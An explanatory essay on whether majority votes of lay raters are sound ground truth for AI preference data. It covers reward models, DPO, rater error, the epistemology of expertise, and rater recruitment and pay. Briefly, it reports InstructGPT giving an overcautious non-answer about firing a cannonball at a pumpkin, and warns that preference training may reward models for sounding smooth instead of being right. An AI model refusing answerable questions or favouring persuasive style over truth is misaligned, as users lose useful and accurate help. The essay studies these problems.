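# How reliable are majority votes by lay raters as ground truth for AI preference data?

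## Preference labels and how they are used

A preference label records that someone judged one output of an AI model better than another for the same prompt. Developers of language models collect many such labels, often from lay raters, who have no professional knowledge of the subject they are judging. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer can keep only the most common verdict. Developers often then treat this majority label as ground truth, training models to reproduce it and scoring them against it.

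Suppose a user asks a chatbot how wings keep an aeroplane up. According to answer A, the wing pushes air down and the air pushes back, and the pressure is lower above the wing than below it. Answer A also includes a caveat that any short explanation leaves something out. Answer B is an incorrect explanation that many people learned at school. According to B, air passing over the curved top of the wing travels farther than the air underneath, so it must speed up to reach the back edge at the same moment, and faster air exerts less pressure. But the two streams have no reason to arrive together, and on a real wing the upper one arrives first. Three raters compare the answers without a textbook and with perhaps a minute to spend. Two of the three choose B, which is crisper and sounds more expert, so the developer records B as the better answer.

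### From votes to scores

The developer can use this label to train a model or to test a finished one. Training usually starts with a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The usual bridge between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

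Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters, and equal scores give a probability of one half. If r_A is 0.3 and r_B is 1.3, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates how likely one player is to beat another from the gap between their ratings.

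Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to each recorded choice. If the developer had kept all three votes on the wing question, the penalty would be smallest with B ahead by about 0.69, because that gap gives B a probability of two thirds. With only the majority label, a larger lead for B always reduces the penalty. Other pairs in the data keep B's score from growing without limit, but the data no longer include the third rater's objection.

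Often, fewer than three raters label a comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that most comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, were labeled by only one contractor because of cost. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, also describe having at most one rater per comparison as usual. Collecting three votes per comparison is therefore more careful than usual practice.

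The scores then steer the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those pairs. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifted the language model towards high-scoring ones. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. No rater judged these answers, so a vote like the one on wings affects this stage only through the pattern the reward model learned from it. That pattern might be the false theory of lift, or something broader,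 such as a tendency to score crisp answers above hedged ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can be used to calculate the score instead. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. A developer can put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is bigger where the model's current ordering contradicts the label. This is sensible if the labels are right, but on the wing question it means that the further the model has moved towards A, the more strongly training pushes it back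 towards B.

Testing a finished model is simpler and only requires counting how often raters prefer its output. The vote on wings would count as a win for whichever model wrote B. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the human-written summary in the dataset. The smaller model trained with human feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries won 43%. Ouyang and colleagues also used rater preference as their main metric, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

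If the same kind of people supply the training labels and the test votes, a model that has learned their misconceptions will keep winning their votes. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding a second group of raters who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did, so the model had not merely fitted the quirks of forty contractors, though the check would miss any false belief that both groups shared. Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that scores answers for truth instead of appeal, are more reassuring. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, except that its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Whatever errors the labels contained, training with them did not make the larger models less truthful on that test.

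### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Suppose five raters who all learned B's version at school judge the wing pair, and all five vote for B. Agreement, meaning how often raters give the same verdict, is perfect. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a better-grounded reference label, here the verdict of someone who works on aerodynamics. In this case it is zero. If three of the five instead know some physics and vote for A, only four of the ten possible pairs of raters agree, so agreement looks poor, but the majority label is right.

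In papers on reward models, "accuracy" can mean agreement with raters rather than factual correctness. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% accuracy for their reward model, meaning that it predicted the choice of raters from its training group in 72.4% of comparisons. On the wing pair, favouring the answer with the correct physics would count as an error.

A label also needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what its user takes it to measure. Someone who asks raters for the "better" answer may get a judgment of correctness, fluency, length or tone. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats, once by choosing between the two responses and once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5. The students agreed with one another about equally well in both formats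 (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.40 and 0.38), but these figures don't show whether the two formats produce the same verdicts. When the same student judged the same pair in both formats, the verdicts matched only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred because two equal ratings count as "no preference"; outright reversals came to about 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the two tasks may be measuring different things, or different aspects of one thing.

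Random errors differ from rater to rater and happen when someone misclicks, skims a paragraph or is tired at the end of a long shift. They tend to cancel out as more votes are added. Shared errors, which many raters make on the same item for the same reason, remain in the majority label. If raters have all learned the same wrong explanation of how wings produce lift, a hundred of them will choose the same wrong label as three would, and the larger margin will make that label look more reliable.

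Christiano and colleagues built random error into their version of the formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the rater still picks the worse option 5% of the time, however large the gap between the two. This doesn't account for items on which most raters make the same mistake. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarisation project, the raters thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and more votes from the same people would have confirmed that preference. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept checking their judgements against the researchers'.

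Errors that raters share can also favour overly cautious answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to reward epistemic humility, which raters may have followed too closely.

Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They use preference labels to select the behaviour they want from everything the model has learned. For any given misconception, this works only if most of the raters don't believe it.

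All of this assumes that the question has a right answer, as the wing question does. A request for a short story about a frog has no right answer, so if two out of three raters prefer the second story, nobody has made a mistake. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates evidence about facts, for which raters need some kind of credentials, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, for which they may only need to represent that community fairly. On a matter of taste, the 2 to 1 split is the finding, and the majority label doesn't record it. Real prompt collections contain many requests of both kinds. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%. These categories don't fully separate fact from taste, because a story can contain a false date and a correct explanation can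 be tedious to read. A rater may therefore have to weigh truth against taste within a single comparison.

### Where the labels come from

Lay raters were first used on tasks they could judge without expertise. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which anyone can judge by watching whether it lands on its feet.

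Raters had to do more in the 2020 summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, who collected 64,832 comparisons. To catch a misstatement in a summary, raters had to read the original post, but everything they needed to judge it was on the screen. The researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and used raters because they lacked the time to do the comparisons themselves.

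The prompts for InstructGPT (2022) could be about almost anything, and raters often needed facts that were not in the prompt or the responses to decide which response was better. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This helps with a question about foreign tax law, which most people know they can't judge, but a rater who remembers the school explanation has no reason to skip the wing question.

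Human votes are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection". The passage doesn't state how many votes each comparison receives or how they are combined. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text, which could refer to labels from people or from machines. Researchers also continue to release human votes. In 2025, Zhilin Wang and colleagues published HelpSteer3-Preference, an open collection of human preference labels across many tasks and languages, which *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) cites.

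It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a current model relies on these votes, because developers have alternatives. One is the model judge, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person. Coyne calls this a major new trend and cites early studies in which it did about as well as human feedback, or better, at much lower cost. In a variant called constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model applies them to the outputs.

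Training can reward a model without any vote when a program can check the result, by comparing a final number or running code against tests. For other tasks, researchers are working on rubrics, which break quality down into a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Papers from 2026 include *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, on combining rubric scores, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, on fields where no automatic check exists. These papers are evidence of active research, but they don't show how far any particular company has replaced its raters.

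## Deciding what a vote can establish and whose verdict should count

Two of the three raters in the wing example chose the false explanation. They may have done their job well if the developer hired them to find out which answer ordinary users like better, but they failed if they were hired to find the correct explanation. Coyne argues that developers seldom say which job they mean, although the choice affects whom they should recruit, what they should ask and how they should use the votes.

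### Three jobs for a rater

The simplest job for raters is what Coyne calls extension. The designers of a model can't judge every output themselves, so raters judge outputs the way the designers would. If the designers think a rater got an item wrong, they can overrule the label, because it was meant to match their own judgement.

Raters' votes can also serve as evidence, which is useful when raters know something the designers don't. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In both cases the designers would be irrational to ignore the votes just because they disagree with them.

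Finally, raters can have authority, meaning that they settle a question because of who they are, much as a legislature does, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it remains unconvinced. Coyne doubts that a single hired rater has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to abide by their decision.

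Each job calls for a different design:

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the designers do | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or people who are good at reading the community | A random, representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
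| Does agreement among raters support the labels? | Yes, as does a match with the designers' own labels | Yes, according to Coyne | No | No |
| What to keep | Usually the majority label | The majority label may be enough | The vote shares | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Small changes in wording can shift people's answers, and many instructions are so vague that raters can read them as different tasks. Coyne's example is "Evaluate whether this output is offensive." One rater might apply what she takes to be company policy, while another consults his own feelings and a third guesses what most people think. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

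When raters are meant to represent different views, low agreement is not a sign of failure, and removing the dissenters would discard some of those views. On matters of fact, Coyne takes agreement to suggest that raters are converging on a real standard. But that inference is safe only if their mistakes are mostly random, since raters who share an error also agree.

The advice on what to keep depends on what the votes are supposed to measure. Under extension, the only target is the designers' preferences, so disagreement is noise. For facts, Coyne allows a single label, citing Condorcet's theorem that larger groups are more likely to vote for the truth under certain conditions. When the votes measure a community's standards, the developer wants to know the spread of opinion. Under authority, the choice is harder because someone has to decide how much weight minorities should get. One common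 defence of majority rule is that people who lose one vote may win the next.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for applicants. A vote among such raters estimates what OpenAI's researchers would have said. Coyne classifies a 2022 Anthropic study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues under evidence. Its researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and they did not filter the workers by agreement.

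A developer can't combine extension with authority, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that gives the raters their authority. If a company does this and then tells the public that ordinary people made the decisions, it shifts responsibility onto people who had little say. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne, borrowing an example from the philosopher David Estlund, says we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the correct verdict and because courts select jurors at random. Extension and evidence can also be combined in one special case, when the designers want only the correct answer. Extending their judgement then means finding people who know it.

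### A sentence about Stalin and a dose of medicine

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) quotes several examples from the instruction sheet OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters. One, classed in the sheet as potentially harmful, is an output claiming that Stalin had good reason to believe his enemies were plotting against him and took the precautions he needed to secure his rule.

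If the raters' job is extension, the instruction sheet determines the label. A rater should mark the sentence even if she thinks it fairly summarizes how Stalin saw things, and OpenAI can check her label against its own and keep the majority's verdict.

If the raters' job is to provide evidence, OpenAI must specify what their verdicts are evidence of. To learn whether such sentences do harm, it might recruit historians, people who study propaganda and people whose families Stalin persecuted. Coyne points out that often only the people affected can foresee how something will hurt them, so a wide range of raters matters more here than a proportional sample. To learn whether a community finds the sentence offensive, OpenAI would need a sample of that community, and it should record the share of raters who gave each answer. If 30% of the sample object, a majority label of "not offensive" leaves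 no record of their objection.

If the vote had authority, a representative panel would decide whether the chatbot may write the sentence, and OpenAI would accept the decision. InstructGPT's contractors could not have served as such a panel, because they weren't a representative sample of any obvious public. González Barman and colleagues reproduce a voluntary survey of the contractors in which 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about 89% had a university degree.

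Coyne also gives the example of whether a model's judgement about a medication dosage is correct, which is a question of fact. Extension makes little sense here unless the designers know some pharmacology, because raters would otherwise be copying guesses. Authority makes no sense, because a panel's vote can't make a dose safe. A panel could, however, decide whether the chatbot should give doses or send people to a pharmacist. Similarly, Coyne treats who won the 2020 US election as a matter of fact, but would let the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or decline to answer.

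The remaining option is to treat the vote as evidence, as Coyne recommends. His stated reason is that the designers know no more about dosages than the raters do. That is a reason not to defer to the designers, but it doesn't make lay raters a better source. Under Coyne's rule for factual questions, raters should have relevant expertise, as pharmacists or doctors do. Votes from anyone else may still be good evidence of which answer people find convincing.

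A rater often has to judge a whole answer at once, including the dose, the tone and the warnings. Coyne would let the company decide the tone, since it owns the product, and let people with relevant knowledge judge the dose. He therefore recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, choosing raters and questions to suit each one. This costs more, and he admits that it does not settle how much each quality should count when they conflict. But raters who cast a single vote for the "better" answer also weigh the qualities against each other, and nobody can see what weights they used.

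### Numbers and expertise

Once a developer has chosen to ask a question of fact, it must decide whose verdict to accept. Representation, one of the two justifications for majority voting, doesn't help with this. If most of a population believes the mistaken theory of lift taught in school, most of a perfectly representative sample of raters will believe it too.

The other appeal is to the number of people who agree, and its strength depends on how they came to agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his credibility. Goldman also argues that hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four simply repeat it. Raters who have never met may be in a similar position if they all learned the same thing from the same textbook.

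Some philosophers think Goldman's conclusion is too strong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that the non-independence principle behind Goldman's argument always holds. An exception would be ten people who each look carefully for a trustworthy physicist and all settle on the same one. Their agreement is some evidence that she is trustworthy, even if they then believe everything she tells them. But lay raters who half remember a school lesson haven't chosen their source that carefully.

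Experts' verdicts have a different claim to be counted, based on the experts' training and record of being right. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, has more of them (or fewer false ones) than the vast majority of people, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Knowing more than most people isn't enough. Someone who has read that the school theory of lift is wrong, but knows nothing else about wings, knows more than many raters but isn't an expert on aerodynamics.

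Goldman's main question is how a novice could sensibly choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- how other experts rate them, including through degrees and other credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A lay rater comparing two chatbot answers faces much the same problem with less to go on. The answers come without names, credentials or track records, and the rater may not have time to find out what experts think, which leaves only the arguments. Goldman notes that a novice may understand a claim and still be unable to judge whether it is true, as with the claim that the two streams of air must reach the back of the wing together. The novice can look for indirect signs instead. If one expert in a debate answers every objection and the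 other never manages a rebuttal, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Raters can't use this sign, because the two chatbot answers don't respond to each other.

Lay raters can still notice how smoothly someone makes a case, but Goldman warns against relying on this. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers demeanour an especially bad guide where people can make a lot of money from it. Training on preference labels may similarly reward models for sounding smooth.

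The developer is better placed than the rater to judge expertise, because it can examine the people it recruits. It can ask for degrees, but Goldman points out that these also rest on agreement, since a field's authorities certify people who have learned what those authorities take to be its basic facts and methods. Degrees therefore can't help the developer detect a mistake that the whole field shares.

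Track records are more independent, but a novice often can't tell which past answers were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) describes Goldman's way around this problem. A layperson can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse fifteen years ahead when it is made, but anyone in the right place at the predicted time can see whether it happens. A developer can similarly test candidates on questions whose answers have since become checkable. Many questions people ask chatbots can't be tested this way, so the developer has to extrapolate from those that can.

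### Reasons that others can inspect

A third ground for accepting a verdict is that someone has given reasons for it that others can check. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates uses a law court to show why being right isn't enough for knowledge. In a robbery or assault case without eyewitnesses, orators and lawyers can't teach the court what happened in the short time the water-clock allows, but they can persuade it, sometimes of the truth. Such a verdict is correct, but Socrates says the court has judged without knowledge. Theaetetus then recalls hearing that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by a reason.

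Raters also judge under time pressure, and the text they read may persuade them without teaching them anything. If the correct answer on wings had been the crisp one and all three raters had chosen it for its crispness, the label would have been right. But the reward model would have learned from a choice that had nothing to do with physics, and on the next question the crisp answer might be wrong.

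Socrates' case differs from the question about wings because only an eyewitness could know what happened, so no amount of explanation would have given the court that knowledge. A rater with an hour and a good textbook could learn enough physics to understand why B is wrong, so the obstacle is mostly time and money.

The argument against relying on votes is that a preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why. The same choice could come from a sound calculation, a false memory or a liking for short sentences, and counting choices doesn't reveal which. Majority approval therefore doesn't show that raters had good grounds for approving an answer. It also doesn't show that the answer's reasoning supports its conclusion, since an answer can, for example, give the right dose after a wrong calculation.

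Asking raters for their reasons helps, but the majority's view on each reason can contradict its final verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three judges deciding whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if he had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway. One judge thinks both conditions hold, another accepts only the obligation, and the third accepts only the action. The court therefore finds by two votes to one that he had the obligation, by two to one that he did the action, and by two to one that he isn't liable, even though each judge's views are consistent. A developer who collects only final verdicts won't see such contradictions.

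A defender of voting can reply that people often rely on sources without knowing the reasons behind them. Train passengers, for example, trust a platform announcement without asking how the announcer knows. Similarly, Goldman argues that a novice who doesn't know an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, he applies a similar idea to groups, arguing that a group's belief can be justified because a reliable process combined its members' beliefs. Majority voting could be such a process. If a developer had found that votes by three lay raters matched pharmacists' verdicts on 98% of several thousand dosage questions, it could sensibly accept the next vote of the same kind without reading an explanation.

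This reply seems right to the extent that someone has made the comparison. Goldman's account also requires that the method give true results when it starts from true beliefs, and that enough of the members were justified in their beliefs to begin with. Majority voting easily meets the first condition but still gives a false result on wings, because most of the raters' beliefs were false. The raters might even meet the second condition, since it is usually reasonable to believe a physics teacher. Their beliefs would then be justified but false, and a developer who wants correct labels would still get incorrect ones.

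The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes a stricter test. According to the Encyclopedia, she holds that a group's belief is justified only if fully disclosing the evidence and then discussing it rationally would not reveal something that undermines the belief. The wing vote could easily fail this test. If the third rater voted for A because she knew that the two streams of air don't arrive together, a short conversation might have changed the result, but the vote gave her no chance to explain. Few developers could afford to have raters discuss every comparison, but Lackey's test gives a reason to ask dissenters for an explanation when the stakes are high.

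### Whether the number of believers is evidence

Boyer-Kassem makes a different argument against majority voting in *Beyond Numbers*. He argues that when people can grade several claims, only the grades matter as evidence, not how many people believe each claim.

In his example, three scientists grade two hypotheses on a scale of Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Vote |
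|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Fair | Good | B |
| Bob | Poor | Fair | B |
| Carmen | Excellent | Poor | A |

Hypothesis B wins the vote by two to one. But A's grades, from best to worst, are Excellent, Fair and Poor, while B's are Good, Fair and Poor. A's best grade is higher and the other two are the same, so the vote has picked the hypothesis with the worse set of grades. Boyer-Kassem thinks this happens because voting discards information. Each scientist reduces two grades to one choice, so the count doesn't show how far apart the grades were.

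His other example shows that the winner can depend on whether a losing option, or "irrelevant alternative", is on the list. Nine experts choose among three hypotheses, and A gets four votes, B three and C two. If C drops out, its two supporters move to B, which then beats A by five to four. This could affect a developer who asks raters to pick the best of three or more outputs, but not one who asks them to compare only two.

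Boyer-Kassem's remedy is Majority Judgment, a rule Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for elections and competitions. Everyone grades every option, and the option with the highest median grade wins. In the example, both options have a median grade of Fair, and the tie-break, which uses the grades on either side of the median, puts A first.

Boyer-Kassem shows that votes lose information, but he does not show that they contain none. If each rater is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are at least partly independent, then learning that two more raters chose A should raise one's confidence in A. Boyer-Kassem objects, fairly, that people's opinions are rarely independent. But this applies to grades as well, and he himself says that a grade from someone who half depends on another person should count half. Taking the median grade also depends on counting raters,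 because the median is the highest grade that a majority thinks the option deserves.

His example also relies on everyone using the grades the same way. If Carmen says "Excellent" where Alice would say "Good", A's advantage disappears. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often gave inconsistent verdicts when they switched between rating and choosing, so a developer can't assume that grades are a cleaner version of the same judgement.

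Boyer-Kassem concedes that counting votes may be the only option when votes are all that people have left behind. Using a scale like the one he recommends, he rates Majority Judgment as very good and majority rule as fair, or good for binary questions. A preference label looks binary, but both answers can be bad, and a vote for the less bad one doesn't show that. Grading each answer separately might, but it wouldn't correct an error the raters share.

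### When disagreement is information

Coyne cites *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, to support the view that agreement is sometimes the wrong goal. Raters who represent a varied public, or who are setting a new standard instead of applying an old one, have no reason to agree. If they split, the developer learns something about the public or the question.

González Barman and colleagues make a broader case for keeping disagreement in RLHF. They argue that people with different social positions notice different things, and that the blind spots in one view often become visible only when it is compared with another. In primatology, for example, accounts of social hierarchies centred on males and overlooked the active role of females until more women entered the field. They propose recruiting a wider range of raters, having a diverse panel help write the instructions,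 and building reward models that take minority views into account instead of averaging them away. A more unusual suggestion is to ask some raters to judge as liberals and others as conservatives, so that they pull the model in different directions. They present these ideas as tentative and report no experiments showing that the resulting models would be better.

The case is strongest where no single answer is correct for everyone. The authors mention that languages classify relatives differently, so speakers of two languages may answer a question about kinship differently without either being wrong. A split over whether a joke is offensive can reflect real differences within the audience. So can a split over how formal a chatbot should be, although Coyne thinks the company may then do as it likes.

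Even so, González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist values from the instructions, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary. That boundary rules out values that few people would defend openly, but it gives no guidance on a rater who is decent, sincere and wrong about a fact. One of the rules OpenAI gave its raters was that an output should not say that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a third of raters believe that she has, the split may be useful to someone who studies political beliefs, but the claim is still false and a reward model should not give it partial credit.

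In one sense, pluralism does apply to facts, as the primatology example shows. The women who entered the field brought observations that others had missed, and the accounts improved because other researchers could examine those observations. A dissenting rater may also know something the majority doesn't. But her vote helps only if someone follows it up, since a one-third vote share looks the same whether the minority has an insight or a misconception.

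The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of factual disagreement. Two friends of equal ability split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Many philosophers think both should now be less confident. If one of them redoes the sum several times with a calculator, it may be reasonable for her to trust the result even if her friend still disagrees. Similarly, a developer whose raters disagree about a drug dose can consult a reference book or a pharmacist, and may need to do so even when the raters are unanimous.

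## Choosing raters and collecting their votes

Once a developer knows what its votes should measure, it has to choose raters, tell them what to look for and decide how to pay them. Each of these choices can change the labels.

### Recruiting and screening

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. They checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, and about how to rank several outputs. They graded the replies that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by their demographics. These tests are a reasonable way to find people who judge as the designers do, but they would not show whether a candidate understands a technical subject, such as how wings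 produce lift.

OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group of raters from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and screening may have improved the labels in ways that agreement doesn't measure.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter approach used at Anthropic. The researchers invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with a model and choose between its replies. About 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers reviewed only those workers closely. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting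 questions are also better judges of answers. They vetted freelancers from another platform, Upwork, in a similar way.

The theory was not well supported. When the researchers later labeled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. The figure also doesn't show which side was right. Another risk of relying so heavily on about twenty people is that a habit shared by a few of them can affect most of the dataset.

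Chatbot companies can also collect votes from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. This is plausible when quality depends on what the user wanted, since only she knows whether a birthday poem suits her mother. It is much less plausible for facts, because someone who asks how wings work probably doesn't know. Users also have little reason to choose carefully, and the company can't insert test questions with known answers, because users write the prompts. Cai and Li propose estimating how attentive each user is from their past votes and discarding the votes of careless users.

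### Defining "better"

Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. This saves money and avoids imposing the researchers' tastes, but it risks the confusion Coyne describes, in which raters answer different questions.

OpenAI gave raters detailed instructions but changed them during the project. It told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when they judged the finished models. Under the later instructions, raters should still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, as long as the subject wasn't high-stakes.

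Suppose a rater spots answer B's mistake about wings but finds B far easier to follow. Under the training instructions she could vote for B in good faith, but under the later ones her vote would depend on whether she considers a false account of lift "slightly" untruthful. A developer who pools labels from both periods would be combining votes based on different criteria.

The question raters are asked can matter a lot, as Anthropic's data show. Anthropic collected votes on helpfulness and harmfulness in separate conversations. In the harmfulness conversations, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is usually also the most harmful.

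Asking about helpfulness and safety separately can also raise agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared this with asking crowd workers for a single overall preference. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. They also agreed with the researchers more often when asked about each quality separately. This supports Coyne's advice to collect a separate label for each quality, at least where raters would otherwise weigh the qualities differently, but it doesn't show that the labels were more accurate.

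Even with a clear question, raters may disagree about style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They sorted the disputes by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. Errors, including made-up facts, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

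Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. That seems right for the disputes they examined, although they inferred the causes from the texts. But their sample excludes pairs on which everyone agreed, so it can't reveal mistakes that all the raters made.

A developer could remove some of these disputes by telling raters how long an answer should be. This makes sense if the developer already has a policy on length and wants raters to apply it. But if it is trying to learn what users like, the instruction would keep it from finding out.

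### Time, pay and looking things up

For *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues paid MTurk workers 20 cents per comparison to judge which of two Twitter conversations contained more disagreement. They expected each comparison to take about a minute, which would come to $12 an hour. The median time in eight reviews left by workers was 44.5 seconds, or about $16 an hour.

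These rates suit a question that a worker can answer from the text on the screen. But a rater on the same terms who spends five minutes reading about lift before judging the wing pair would earn only $2.40 an hour, while a colleague who answers from memory would still earn $12 or more. Raters paid per item therefore lose money by checking, even if the instructions encourage it.

Hourly pay removes this penalty. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. The researchers also raised pay after workers pointed out that some models responded more slowly, which would have cut the earnings of anyone paid per task.

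Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have found this out by clicking on them. This seems a serious weakness in labels used as ground truth about facts, a use Bai and colleagues did not claim for theirs. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to turn into rules, and thought other methods might be better for teaching honesty.

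Developers who do want factual labels have good reason to let raters look things up and to pay them for the time. OpenAI's raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak, which is better than guessing. But a rater who looks something up may find a page that repeats their misconception and become more confident in it. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing the reference works, though raters would then share any mistakes in those works.

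### Ties and the number of votes

When two answers are about equally good, a rater who must choose may pick at random or go by length or tone. OpenAI encouraged ties in these cases. Anthropic's workers instead indicated how strongly they preferred one reply, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. They gave the remaining comparisons equal weight, whether the preference was strong or mild.

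Allowing ties keeps some guesses out of the data, but it also gives hurried raters an easy way to avoid thinking. Ties can be common. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, students who compared pairs had no preference in 20% of their judgements. Discarding those pairs makes the raters look more decisive than they were.

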